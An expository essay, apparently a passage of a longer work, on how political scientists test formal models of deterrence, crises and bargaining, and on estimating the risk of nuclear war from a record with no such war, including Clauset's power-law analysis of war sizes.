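A later analysis of the same crises adds little independent support. Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, turned a small deterrence game directly into a statistical model and again found that alliances were associated with a greater willingness to attack. Their model classified 93 per cent of the outcomes correctly, but it had 21 adjustable parameters for 58 crises, and they had no new crises to test it on. They could not test the selection effect, because every case in the data begins after the challenger has made its threat.

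For the same reason, Fearon's data could not show whether alliances prevent challenges. Other researchers have studied this with records that include peaceful years, and they disagree. Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, argued that alliances affect a challenger's decision by giving it information about who is likely to intervene. Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers later questioned whether defence pacts deter at all, and Leeds and Johnson defended their earlier finding of deterrence in *Theory, data, and deterrence*. Morrow reanalysed both teams' data in *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?* and found that alliances seem to deter when the two states have a recent history of conflict or alliances, and to provoke when they have none. If that is right, the first half of Fearon's hypothesis holds only for some pairs of states.

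The selection effect did help with a different puzzle. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein had reviewed Huth and Russett's cases and accepted only ten, with at most two successes. They blamed the low success rate on psychological biases that make determined leaders ignore threats. Fearon pointed out that they had excluded the cases in which the threats were not very credible, where opportunists are most common. In the imaginary example, removing the opportunists cuts the success rate from 60 per cent to 20 per cent without anyone being irrational.

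Fearon illustrated this with two German decisions. In 1903 Germany used force against Venezuela, expecting the United States to stay out, and settled when American warships gathered in the Caribbean, although it was doubtful that Theodore Roosevelt would have gone to war. In 1914 the German chancellor apparently thought Russia was about as likely as not to fight for Serbia. Russian mobilisation convinced him that Russia would fight, but he had already accepted that risk. Fearon knew how both crises ended when he chose them, so they show how the selection effect could work but are weaker evidence that it actually occurred.

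### Resolve, strategic voting and published forecasts

Powell's models of nuclear crises produced a result that is harder to compare with data. Strategists had often described such a crisis as a contest in which each side raises the risk of disaster until the less resolved side gives way. Powell found that the more resolved state does not necessarily win if neither knows how resolved the other is.

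A simplified example shows why. Winning is worth 1 to each of two states and giving way is worth 0. Disaster costs state A 4 and state B 9, so A is the more resolved. One more step up carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster, after which the other state, if there has been no disaster, gives way with probability p. If it does not, the state that took the step gives way itself. The step is worth

0.95p − 0.05 × (cost of disaster).

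A will therefore stand firm if p, the chance that the other side gives way, is above about 0.21, and B will if p is above about 0.47. If A thinks there is one chance in ten that B will give way, and B thinks there are eight chances in ten that A will, A backs down and B wins, although B had more to lose. This result can be derived without assuming it, but a historian who judges resolve by who won could never find a case of it.

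Elections provide far more data. In a 1999 reply to Green and Shapiro, Gary Cox argued that rational choice theory does have confirmed content of its own, and his research on voting offers an example. In a contest for one seat, people who care about who wins should desert a candidate who is clearly running third. That candidate's vote should then be tiny compared with the runner-up's. But if the second and third candidates are almost level, voters can't tell which to desert, and both may keep their votes. The ratio of the third candidate's vote to the second's should therefore usually be near 0 or near 1. If people simply voted for their favourite, there would be no reason to expect a gap between those values. Cox found signs of the pattern in some elections and not in others. Donors and party leaders who abandon hopeless candidates could also help create the pattern.

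Bueno de Mesquita went further and published forecasts before the events. Experts supply his bargaining model with each participant's position, influence and interest in the issue, and the model calculates where the bargaining will end. In 1984 he used it to forecast that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would lead Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini. When Khomeini died in 1989, Khamenei became supreme leader and Rafsanjani president.

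The accuracy of such forecasts is disputed. Stanley Feder, who had worked with the method at the CIA, reported in 1995 that it was right about 90 per cent of the time, and that the agency's ordinary analysts did about as well, although the model's forecasts were more precise. Outsiders cannot easily check the record, since Bueno de Mesquita made many of his forecasts for governments and companies. It is also hard to tell how much of the accuracy is due to the experts who supply the numbers. When Robert Thomson and colleagues compared several models on decisions made by the European Union, a simple weighted average of the participants' positions did at least as well as more elaborate models of bargaining. A good forecasting record is stronger evidence that the whole procedure works than that people bargain as the model assumes.

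### Whether the results were original

Walt accepted that formal methods make arguments more precise, but complained that they had produced few new hypotheses about security. He thought much of the work restated what Robert Jervis and Thomas Schelling had already written in ordinary language. In his view, the idea of costly signalling was almost the same as a distinction Jervis drew in 1970 between signals, which a bluffer can easily send, and indices, which are harder to fake.

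Powell replied that by this standard Jervis was unoriginal too. Jervis is famous for his analysis of the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe, but John Herz and Herbert Butterfield had described the basic idea more than twenty-five years before him. Powell also argued that Fearon's distinction differed from Jervis's. An alliance signed before a crisis and a mobilisation during it can both be costly, and would both seem to be indices in Jervis's sense. Fearon argued that they should have opposite effects on whether a threat succeeds, and Powell could not find that claim in Jervis.

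Powell is right about Jervis, but he did not mention that Huth and Russett had reported the alliance result and sketched its explanation ten years earlier. Fearon's contribution was to work out how broadly the explanation applied.

Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow answered instead that models of familiar arguments are useful because they show which familiar conclusions do not follow. Their example is Schelling's account of surprise attack, in which two states that both want peace may still go to war because each fears the other is about to strike. Suppose a state loses 50 if it strikes first and 100 if it is struck first. If it thinks the chance of being struck is above one half, it does better to strike. Powell noticed that the state might also be able to end the crisis by giving up whatever is at stake. If it would lose only 10 by doing so, it will always prefer that to striking first. Once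 either state has this option, nuclear war can occur in Powell's model only by accident.

Schelling and the many writers who followed him had not noticed that they were assuming otherwise. Finding the assumption was an original contribution even though it produced no new data. It also gives historians a reason to examine whether leaders in a crisis believed they could still give way.

The same two authors also defend models that account for several known facts together. With two colleagues, they built a model that accounts for seven patterns in how democracies behave, including that democracies seldom fight one another, often fight other kinds of state and win most of their wars. Because all seven patterns were already known, the model did not predict them. Accounting for all seven is still harder than accounting for one, unless the modellers added a separate assumption for each.

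### Checking a non-trivial result

When a model produces a surprising result, readers can first ask whether the modeller built it into the assumptions. The simplest way to find out is to remove the assumptions one at a time and see which ones the result depends on. Fearon's alliance result depends on challengers knowing about the alliance and losing something if they back down, and neither assumption is about whether threats succeed. His result about military power depends on the extra step in which challengers choose the issue. Riker and Ordeshook, by contrast, explained voting by a sense of duty, which comes close to assuming that people vote.

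It also matters whether the result holds under other reasonable assumptions. Fearon reports that his does not depend on every value for war being equally likely, but he warns that someone should check it in a game where the same states meet repeatedly. Other results about crises have changed when the assumptions changed. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also makes victory more likely. Most models had included only one of these effects, and when he included both, he had to qualify many earlier conclusions. In Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness*, a strong state may even pretend to be weak so that it has the advantage of surprise if war comes, whereas in most earlier models strong states tried to prove their strength.

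A result that survives may still follow from rival theories. For example, valuable territory might attract both allies and determined enemies, so threats on behalf of allies would fail more often even if challengers ignored the alliance. Fearon's theory gives a reason to expect alliances to prevent challenges and this one doesn't, so the disputed research on peaceful years matters more to the choice between them than another analysis of the 58 crises. Signorino and Tarar mention another rival theory, in which challengers threaten a state with an ally only when they expect the ally to stay out, but thought it less likely because allied defenders were more willing to fight.

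Finally, someone must be able to say what observation would count against the result. Fearon's hypothesis could have failed, and it did fail for trade. But his model strictly implies only that a more credible defender will not do better once a crisis has begun, so finding no effect would not have refuted the model.

Results about nuclear crises are harder to test. To test Powell's claim about resolve, historians would need to estimate from private records how much risk each government would have accepted, without being influenced by which of them gave way. His claim about surprise attack would be in doubt if a government deliberately started a nuclear war when it knew it could have ended the crisis by conceding, but researchers cannot set out to observe such a case.

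## The view that models need not predict

Some political scientists think we can learn from models like Powell's without ever observing a nuclear crisis. Powell used his to show that writers since Schelling had relied on an assumption they had not noticed. This finding holds whatever governments do. On this view, Green and Shapiro misunderstood what models are for when they criticized modellers for predicting only what everyone already knew, because many of those modellers did not need to predict anything.

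### Judging a model as a map

Clarke and Primo, in *Modernizing Political Science* (2007), compare a model to a map. A map is an object, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is true. An underground map distorts distances and leaves out the streets, so it is ideal for a passenger but nearly useless to a pedestrian. We should ask whether a map resembles the city closely enough, in the right respects, for our purpose.

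Forecasting is only one of the five purposes that Clarke and Primo list. A model can also provide a foundation for other models, organise known facts, help researchers explore "what if" questions, or lead to ideas that nobody would have guessed. Clarke and Primo illustrate the last purpose with a model by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, in which an agency proposes a budget to voters and a fallback budget takes effect if they reject it. If the typical voter wants a budget of 100 and dislikes a shortfall as much as an excess of the same size, she will accept up to 110 when the fallback is 90, and up to 140 when it is 60. An agency that wants to spend as much as possible therefore benefits from a lower fallback, although most people would expect the opposite.

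Clarke and Primo also praise a model by Christopher Achen of how young people choose a political party. In the model, new voters have no experience of their own, so they rely on their parents' experience, which is a reasonable guide because parents and children tend to have similar positions in society. Achen designed the model to yield facts that were already known, namely the similarity between parents' and children's loyalties, the large number of independents among the young, and the gradual weakening of party loyalties over time. Clarke and Primo write that its success in doing so is "in no sense a test of the model". They agree with Green and Shapiro that such a fit is not evidence, but they don't think Achen needed evidence, because he had organised the facts and found a new question to investigate, namely whether young voters start out more centrist when the parties have changed their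 policies a lot since their parents' time.

In a random sample of 74 articles from three leading journals, Clarke and Primo found that nearly half used or promoted a different approach, in which researchers deduce a prediction from a theory and test the theory by checking the prediction. They argue that such a test can't tell us whether a model is true:

1. A formal model is a deduction, so if all its assumptions are true, its conclusions must be true too.
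2. If the assumptions are true, there is therefore no need to test the conclusions.
3. If any assumption is false, the conclusions may be either true or false, so a successful prediction does not show that the assumptions are true.
4. A failed prediction does show that an assumption is false, but political scientists already know that almost all their assumptions are false.
5. Calling the assumptions "approximately true" does not help, because a deduction guarantees its conclusions only if the assumptions are exactly true.

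Each step is right about what logic guarantees, but evidence can be informative without guaranteeing anything. Testing a prediction can therefore help us judge a model even when we know its assumptions are false. Suppose every model of a certain kind has false assumptions, but half are close enough to reality to get a particular prediction right nine times in ten, while the other half get it right five times in ten. If a model chosen at random gets the prediction right, the chance that it is one of the better ones rises from 50 to 64 per cent. If it gets the prediction wrong, the chance falls to 17 per cent.

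The comparison with maps leads to the same conclusion. Passengers know that an underground map distorts distances, so they would learn nothing by checking the distances. But they would want to know if the map showed the stations in the wrong order, and they could find out by taking a train. Clarke and Primo accept that researchers must show that a model resembles the world in the ways that matter for its purpose. If the purpose is to explain why something happened, it matters whether people had the motives and beliefs that the model gives them, and a researcher can't establish that by deduction.

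### What the prisoner's dilemma proves

Some purposes really do require no data. The raiding game, played for a single year, is an example of the prisoner's dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two suspects who must each decide whether to betray the other. Each state's payoff depends on what both states do:

| | Neighbour holds back | Neighbour raids |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
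| **State raids** | 5 | 1 |

Raiding pays better whatever the neighbour does, so both states raid and get 1, although both would have got 3 by holding back.

This disproves the general claim that when everyone sensibly pursues their own interests, the result can't be worse for all of them than another they could have reached. One consistent counterexample is enough, even if nobody has ever faced these exact payoffs. Theorists have used the same structure to think about arms races, overfishing and races to develop AI.

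Showing that the mechanism operated in a particular case requires other evidence. Suppose a historian finds two states that raided each other every year. They may have been in a prisoner's dilemma. But perhaps raiding brought their rulers so much prestige that mutual raiding was worth 4 to each, and they preferred it to peace. Or perhaps peace was worth 6 to each, and each would have kept it if it had trusted the other to do the same. The raids would look the same in all three cases, so the historian would need to find out, for example, whether the rulers tried to negotiate a peace and what guarantees they asked for.

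Showing that the mechanism is common takes even more evidence. Even if the historian proves that these two states were in a prisoner's dilemma, most other neighbouring states may not have been. A researcher would have to study many pairs of states, including pairs that never raided each other, and work out what the rulers wanted in each case.

### Fables and conditional predictions

Johnson (2020) argues in *Models-As-Fables* that political scientists misdescribe their own work when they say they use models to generate predictions and then test them. He thinks they use models as people use fables, to clarify ideas. Aesop's animals have a few exaggerated traits, and readers learn from what happens when the animals meet. Readers don't test these stories against how real animals behave. The moral of the prisoner's dilemma is that people may fail to cooperate even when they would all benefit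 from it. This gives researchers a reason to study how real communities manage to cooperate, as Elinor Ostrom did.

Johnson's main example is the discovery that majority voting almost never has a stable outcome. The theorists who proved this then asked why real legislatures seem fairly stable, rather than counting unstable ones. They suggested that rules about who may propose what prevent most of the possible changes, and then asked why legislators keep those rules if a majority could change them too. According to Johnson, they learned by building models and thinking about them that small changes in rules can have large effects on outcomes.

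Johnson's critics replied in *Models, Conceptual and Predictive* (2021) that such a moral is already a prediction that if people have these preferences and choose under these rules, the result will be worse for all of them than it could have been. It isn't a forecast, because it doesn't specify when or where anyone will be in that position. Geologists likewise use plate tectonics to explain earthquakes, though they can't say when the next one will happen. The critics concede that much of their disagreement with Johnson may be about words.

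When psychologists and economists had people play the prisoner's dilemma for money in laboratories, the players cooperated more often than the game implies. Game theorists answered that the players may have misunderstood the rules, cared about more than the money, or behaved as if they would meet again. If so, they were not playing a one-off prisoner's dilemma, and their cooperation does not contradict the theorem about that game. The game theorist Ken Binmore is happy with this, and has written that game theorists would like their propositions to be tautologies, as theorems in mathematics are.

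The theorem still holds, but only for people whose preferences exactly match the payoffs. The experimenters had tested a further claim, that offering people the right amounts of money would give them those preferences, and the results counted against it. Anyone who uses the prisoner's dilemma to explain a real arms race has to make a similar claim about what governments want.

*Models, Conceptual and Predictive* also contains a sharper objection to Clarke and Primo. If an explanation needs neither true statements nor correct predictions, it is hard to say why condensing air explains storms better than the activities of Norse gods do. A story about Thor can be clear, memorable and useful for organising known facts. The critics accept, however, that correct predictions about outcomes show only that the evidence is consistent with a model. To find out whether the mechanism operated, a researcher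 must also trace the steps that led to the outcome.

MacDonald (2003), in *Useful Fiction or Miracle Maker*, complained that rational choice theorists defend their theory inconsistently because they have never settled on a philosophy of science. Some philosophers treat a theory as a useful instrument and others as a description of real causes. A theorist who answers complaints about unrealistic assumptions by calling a model a useful fiction can't then cite it as an account of what leaders were really thinking.

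### How much the mathematics settles

Slantchev, who builds models of crises himself, thinks modellers have oversold their rigour. They can prove whether a set of strategies is an equilibrium, but not that they chose the right players, options or definition of equilibrium, or that their symbols represent what the modellers say they do.

Slantchev's example of a misleading model concerns the old idea that wars happen when both sides are optimistic about winning. In 2007 Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay proved that rational states could not go to war for this reason if both had to agree to fight. A journal referee then cited the proof as a reason to reject another scholar's paper. Slantchev found no error in the mathematics, but he and Ahmer Tarar noticed that the proof covered only situations in which either side could avoid war by choosing to negotiate, on terms that did not depend on how well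 each expected to do in a war. That would be like assuming that Iraq could have ended its war with ISIS by stopping the fighting and imposing a peace that gave ISIS nothing. Slantchev compares the theorem to saying that all flying pigs speak Chinese, which is true because there are no flying pigs. Fey and Ramsay were not persuaded, and no calculation could settle the dispute, because they and their critics disagreed about what real crises are like.

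The labels in a model can be just as arbitrary. The management scholar Richard Rumelt once complained that if a bank president set his trousers on fire in the street, some game theorist would explain it as rational. Slantchev shows how such an explanation would work. Suppose presidents know whether their banks are sound but depositors don't. Attracting deposits raises a president's payoff by 3, while burning his trousers lowers it by 1 if his bank is sound and by 5 if it is failing. Then only presidents of sound banks will burn their trousers, and depositors will be right to trust them. The model sounds absurd, but if we replace "burns his trousers" with "opens the books to an auditor", the same equations describe something sensible.

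Slantchev concludes that we should use models to explore ideas and tell clear stories. He admires a model by Fearon that treats war as a costly way of dividing something. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, state A would win a war with probability 0.6, and fighting would cost each state 10. A can expect 50 from war and B 30. Any peaceful division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both, so we have to ask why they would fight. Fearon turned a vague question about the causes of war into a precise one without needing data.

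Slantchev is less convincing when he plays down evidence about which story is right. He discovered that one of the measures in Huth and Russett's data on crises recorded each side's overall strength, adjusted for distance, which everyone could have known before the crisis began. Researchers had thought it recorded the forces at the scene just before the fighting or the retreat. Signorino and Tarar had found that this measure was strongly associated with successful threats. Their finding therefore counts against Fearon's selection effect, although it had seemed to support it when the measure was misread.

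Slantchev says this should not shake our confidence in Fearon's argument, because the argument makes sense, but he thinks a rival model should. In that model the defender chooses how many troops to mobilise. It knows that only determined challengers threaten a strong defender, so it mobilises more, and its threats then succeed more often. This also makes sense, but it implies that visibly stronger defenders will do better once a crisis has begun, whereas Fearon's basic argument implies that they will do no better or even worse. Both mechanisms are possible, and we can find out which has the larger effect only by studying actual crises with measures that record what researchers think they record.

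### Explaining one episode in medieval Genoa

In *Analytic Narratives* (1998), Robert Bates, Avner Greif, Margaret Levi, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Barry Weingast each used rational choice theory to explain a particular episode or institution. They wanted to explain what had happened, so their book is a good test of how useful a model can be without making predictions.

Greif's chapter is about Genoa, a city that had rival clans and grew rich from Mediterranean trade. Mongin (2018) summarises the puzzle in *Analytic Narratives*, a handbook chapter that shares the book's title. Elected consuls governed Genoa from 1096. The clans kept the peace until 1164 and then fought a civil war for thirty years. In 1194 the city came under a *podestà*, a magistrate from outside Genoa, and peace returned. The clans' relative strength had hardly changed, so Greif wanted to know why they had cooperated, then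 fought, then cooperated again.

In his first model, each clan wants to control the consulate and take a larger share of the profits from trade. Peace lasts only while each clan spends enough on soldiers and fortifications to deter the others. A threat from the German Emperor makes control less attractive, because the clan in charge bears the burden of any foreign war. The clans can then spend less on deterring one another and more on trade. This would explain why Genoa traded most successfully near the end of the first peace, when the Emperor was threatening it, and why the clans fought when the threat receded.

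The *podestà* is a third player in the second model. If one clan attacks and the other resists, he joins the clan that resists. If the other clan gives in, he makes a deal with the attacker. For example, seizing the city might be worth 10 to a clan, and fighting might reduce its payoff by 3. With an even chance of victory, attacking is worth 5 − 3 = 2, so the clan attacks. If the *podestà*'s help for its rival cuts the chance to 0.1, attacking is worth 1 − 3 = −2, so the clan doesn't attack. The rival has good reason to resist, since the *podestà* will help it only if it does.

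Elster (2000), in *Rational Choice History*, objected that the book's contributors inferred people's motives from the outcomes they were trying to explain. With the imaginary numbers above, the clan attacks without a *podestà* only if the city is worth more than 6 to it. If we think the city was worth that much only because the clans fought, the civil war can't also be evidence for the model. The same problem arises if we infer a Challenger's estimate of resistance from the fact that it did not attack.

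The book contains an answer, which Levi and Weingast later repeated in *Analytic Narratives and Case Studies*. They describe a country that maintains a large army and a neighbour that does not attack it. Perhaps the army deters the neighbour, or perhaps the neighbour never wanted to attack and the army is a waste of money. Both explanations fit the peace, so the researcher has to look outside the game for evidence of what the neighbour believed.

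Greif can do this for part of his account. Historians have described how the *podestà* was paid and what forces he had, so a reader can check whether he would have gained by helping the clan that resisted. It is much harder to find out how much each clan valued control of the city, or how seriously it took the Emperor. Some critics also object that the Emperor, not the Genoese, introduced the office. That matters to any explanation of why Genoa adopted the office, but Greif could still be right about why it kept the peace.

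When researchers can't test the main claim, Levi and Weingast suggest that they test something else it implies. Weingast and Douglass North had argued that the English revolution of 1688 made the government's promises to repay its debts believable. There was only one such revolution, but if they were right, lenders should have become more willing to lend. Government debt had never been much above 5 per cent of national income in the seventeenth century, and it rose to 40 per cent within eight years. England was also at war with France and needed the money, but needing to borrow doesn't usually make lenders trust a government more.

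Replying to other critics in *Analytic Narratives Revisited*, Bates, Greif and colleagues (2000) admitted that scholars usually know a lot about a case before they model it. They recommended moving back and forth between the model and the evidence, much as advocates of retroduction do, and rejecting a model that needs too much help from outside factors. They also warned against using a standard game such as the prisoner's dilemma without adapting it, because the same game can imply that a society solves its problem or fails to, depending on the circumstances.

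This is sensible advice for building a model, but researchers can't test the result against the same facts that guided the revisions. The debt figures and the *podestà*'s pay can serve as evidence because they are not the outcomes the models were meant to explain. Bates and his co-authors therefore still use prediction. When they can't predict the outcome of a case, they look for predictions about its details.

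### From possible to probable

A theorist who only wants to show that something is possible can ignore all this. But people often cite models of war in arguments about how likely war is, and a possibility result can't answer that question. Suppose a fraction s of disputes have the structure of a prisoner's dilemma and always end badly, while the rest end badly 5 per cent of the time. The share of all disputes that end badly is then

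s + 0.05(1 − s).

The share is about 6 per cent if s is 0.01 and 62 per cent if s is 0.6. The theorem about the prisoner's dilemma contains no information about s.

The deterrence game gave peace a probability of 0.9, but only by assuming that every value of q was equally likely. If Challengers always put the chance of resistance above 0.1, the probability of peace is 1, and if they always put it below 0.1, the probability is 0. A modeller who wants to use the game to estimate the probability of nuclear war must first find evidence outside the game of what leaders believe.

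## What a record without catastrophes can show

The years without a nuclear war may provide such evidence, since we can ask how probable a model makes them. When Hiroshima marked the 81st anniversary of the atomic bombing on 6 August 2026, Japan was still the only country to have suffered such attacks, according to Xinhua's *Japan's Hiroshima marks 81st anniversary of atomic bombing* (2026).

People draw opposite conclusions from those 81 years. *Hiroshima marks 81st atomic bomb anniversary* (Yamaguchi, 2026) reports that Hiroshima's mayor complained at the ceremony that too many leaders still consider nuclear deterrence realistic. Japan's prime minister, who also attended, leads a government that supports deterrence.

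### The arithmetic of zero events

Martin Hellman, a co-inventor of public key cryptography who later studied nuclear risk, compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss. Tails means there was no nuclear war that year. When he wrote, the coin had come up tails 66 times in a row, which made it hard to estimate the chance of heads.

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is p every year, and what happens in one year does not affect the next. The chance of 81 years without an attack is then (1 − p)<sup>81</sup>.

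| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without an attack |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% |
| 3.6% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The record is strong evidence against a risk of 10 per cent a year, which would have given us about one chance in 5,000 of getting this far. If we reject any yearly risk that gives the record less than a 5 per cent chance, the highest we can still accept is

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/81</sup> ≈ 0.036,

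or about 3.6 per cent. There is no matching lower bound, because a risk of zero fits the record perfectly.

The record is much less useful for choosing between low risks. A yearly risk of 0.1 per cent makes it only about twice as probable as a risk of 1 per cent does. Someone who had thought the two risks equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 68 per cent. The peace would have to last about 330 years in all to be 20 times as probable under the lower risk as under the higher one.

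People often get a single best estimate from a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. After s events in n years, the rule gives the chance of an event next year as (s + 1)/(n + 2). With no events in 81 years, this is 1/83, or about 1.2 per cent.

Laplace's rule assumes that every value of p between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. That is a strange assumption about nuclear war, since it implies an average risk of 50 per cent a year in 1945. Suppose we had instead thought that the risk was between 0 and 1 per cent a year, with every value equally likely. Our average estimate would have been 0.5 per cent in 1945 and would now be about 0.43 per cent, so 81 years without a nuclear war would have changed it only slightly.

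The estimate also depends on which years and events we count. If we include 1945 as a year in which a state used nuclear weapons, Laplace's rule gives 2/84, or 2.4 per cent. If we count only from August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and a war between two nuclear powers became possible, the rule gives 1/79, or 1.3 per cent.

This kind of estimate has had at least one success. *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the record of a US National Academies workshop, includes an example from Markus Gesmann, who researches insurance markets. Before any airliners had collided in mid-air, a simple Bayesian model put the chance of a collision at about 14 per cent a year. Between 1955 and 2015 there were 11 collisions with more than 100 deaths, a rate of about 18 per cent a year.

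After any five years without an event, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/7, or 14 per cent, that one will happen in the next year, so it would have given the same figure for a nuclear attack in August 1950. Someone who treated this as a fixed yearly risk would have put the chance of the next 76 years passing without a nuclear attack at about one in 120,000, while someone who revised the estimate every year would have put it at about 7 per cent. The figure turned out to be about right for airliners but was probably far too high for nuclear weapons, and nobody could have known this from the five years alone.

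### When the risk changes

All these calculations assume that the risk stayed constant. Three hypothetical histories of the nuclear age each have a 44 per cent chance of producing the same record. In the first, the risk was 1 per cent every year. In the second, it was 2 per cent a year for the first 40 years and 0.02 per cent a year for the next 41. In the third, it was 0.02 per cent a year for 41 years and has been 2 per cent a year since. The risk today is a hundred times higher in the third history than in the second.

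There are good reasons to doubt that the risk stayed constant. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) lists changes that include the collapse of the Soviet Union, more nuclear states, and new technologies such as hypersonic weapons, cyber capabilities and artificial intelligence. Hellman also accepts that the risk changes, and applies his estimate only to the next year and, more cautiously, the next few decades. Gesmann describes a similar problem for storm insurers, who have a huge database of past weather but have to judge how far they can still rely on it as the climate changes.

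The years may not be independent either. The 2023 report said that any assessment must reflect dependencies, though it was discussing scenarios for nuclear war, not runs of peaceful years. If one decade in ten is dangerous, with a risk of 10 per cent a year, and the others carry no risk, the average risk is 1 per cent a year. The chance of eight decades without an attack is then about 58 per cent, compared with 45 per cent if the risk were spread evenly. If danger comes in clusters, 81 peaceful years are weaker evidence than 81 independent years would be, because we may have had few dangerous decades.

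### Deterrence or luck

Two popular explanations of the peace are that deterrence works and that we have been lucky. The peace had a 92 per cent chance of lasting this long if deterrence kept the risk at 0.1 per cent a year, but only a 44 per cent chance if the risk was 1 per cent a year and we survived by luck. The record therefore supports deterrence, but only by about two to one.

Even this small advantage depends on numbers that both sides chose after seeing the record. Someone who attributes the record to luck and puts the risk at 3 per cent a year would give that record only an 8 per cent chance, but could raise the chance to 67 per cent by lowering the risk to 0.5 per cent. The yearly risk is a free parameter, like q in the deterrence game. Nobody in 2026 says that deterrence fails one year in five, because anyone who believed that in 1945 has had to change their mind.

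To compare the two explanations fairly, we would need to know what their supporters would have said in 1945. Suppose the believer in deterrence would have considered every risk from 0 to 1 per cent equally likely, and the believer in luck every risk from 0 to 10 per cent. Averaged over those ranges, the record has a 68 per cent chance under deterrence and a 12 per cent chance under luck, so it favours deterrence by a factor of between five and six. The advantage would shrink again with narrower or more similar ranges, and the ranges used here are also guesses made in hindsight.

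In *What Are the Odds*, Carl Lundgren used Bayes's theorem and other statistical reasoning to estimate that the expected probability of nuclear war over the historical period he studied was greater than 50 per cent. Unless the probability was far above 50 per cent, the absence of nuclear war is only weak evidence against his estimate.

Deterrence and luck are also compatible. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, deterrence succeeds in 99 years out of 100, but getting through 81 years without a nuclear war still took some luck. Even a very low risk may not be due to deterrence, since leaders may never have wanted a nuclear war. We can use the record to help estimate how often nuclear war happens, but not to explain why it happens so rarely.

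### From small wars to large ones

When a catastrophe has never happened, researchers sometimes estimate its frequency from smaller events of the same kind. In the mid-twentieth century, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson noticed that the sizes of wars follow a regular pattern, with many small wars, fewer large ones and a very few enormous ones. *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) tested this pattern with modern methods on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003.

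Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, explains the results further. Above about 7,000 battle deaths, war sizes closely fit a power law. The chance that a war of at least 7,061 deaths will reach x deaths or more is approximately

(x/7,061)<sup>−0.53</sup>.

Wars at least ten times as large are therefore about 3.4 times as rare. Human height, by contrast, varies so little that nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

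This formula lets us estimate the chance of another war as deadly as the Second World War, which caused about 16.6 million battle deaths. That is about 2,356 times 7,061, so the formula gives a war that has passed 7,061 deaths a 1.6 per cent chance of growing that large. A new war has begun every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 a century, and about 28 of those should pass 7,061 deaths. The expected number of wars that large is then about 0.46 a century, and the chance of at least one is about 37 per cent. Clauset's fuller calculation gives 43 per cent.

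For a war so much larger than the typical one, a small error in the exponent changes the estimated chance a great deal. Clauset estimates the exponent at 0.53, plus or minus 0.07. The chance of such a war in a century rises to 55 per cent if the exponent is 0.46 and falls to 23 per cent if it is 0.60.

Clauset also calculated how long we should expect to wait for a war with a billion battle deaths. The median was 1,339 years, with a 5 per cent chance of less than 400 years and a 5 per cent chance of more than about 11,000. In the Nautilus article *Here’s Why Our Postwar “Long Peace” Is Fragile*, he warned against treating these figures as predictions. He had calculated them to see what would follow if the pattern never changed. Since no war in human history has been nearly so large, he concluded that the pattern must have been different at some time before the last two centuries.

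Extrapolating to nuclear war also assumes that a nuclear war would be an ordinary war between states that grew very large. A deterrence theorist would object that fear of nuclear weapons stops wars between nuclear-armed rivals from growing past a certain point, so the curve should end there. A pessimist could object that missiles can kill millions in an hour, so a war that passes that point may grow much faster than the curve implies. Neither can use the 95 wars to prove the other wrong, because in none of them did both sides use nuclear weapons.

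A newer study offers a reason why one curve might describe both small and large wars. Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, examined how battle deaths changed from year to year in wars between 1946 and 2008. A war was about as likely to become ten times deadlier the next year as ten times less deadly. Very large civil wars were an exception and tended to de-escalate, but wars between states showed no such tendency. If large wars are small wars that escalated several times in this way, we can learn something about large wars from small ones.

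However, Clauset and colleagues had only 97 of these yearly changes for wars between states, from 18 conflicts, and yearly figures show little about escalation that might happen within a day. To reproduce the sizes of such wars over the past 200 years, they also had to increase the intensity of fighting in a model they had developed for civil wars. The adjustment is reasonable, but it means that part of the match is accommodation. They found that escalation makes the final size of a war enormously uncertain even after it has begun.

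### Whether 1945 was a turning point

If deterrence or anything else made the world safer after the Second World War, the pattern of wars should have changed. Clauset defined a large war as one in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. There were 19 between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years. People often call this quieter period the long peace.

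To find out whether chance alone could explain a long period with few large wars, Clauset simulated histories in which a war's chance of being large never changed. He kept the dates on which the 95 wars began, but gave each war a size drawn at random from the sizes of all 95. In 62 per cent of the simulated histories, there was a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11 per cent contained a period as violent as 1914 to 1939, with ten large wars beginning in 27 years or less.

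The 62 per cent figure is the chance of finding such a peaceful stretch somewhere in the whole period. If someone had named the years 1940 to 2003 in advance, the chance would have been much lower. About 24 large wars began in 181 years, so we should expect about 8.5 in any 64 years. A simple calculation puts the chance of five or fewer at about 15 per cent, which is still too high for most statisticians to rule out luck.

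Clauset then asked how long the peace would have to last before it differed significantly from his simulations. He extended the simulations past 2003 and compared them with a future in which large wars kept occurring once every 12.8 years. The difference took another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would have taken only a few decades less.

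Clauset acknowledges that with so few large wars the test can easily miss a real change, and he concludes only that any change cannot have been dramatic. He also points out that researchers have good evidence that alliances, trade and democracy reduce the risk of war. A test that also used information about who fought whom, and why, might need fewer years of data to detect a change.

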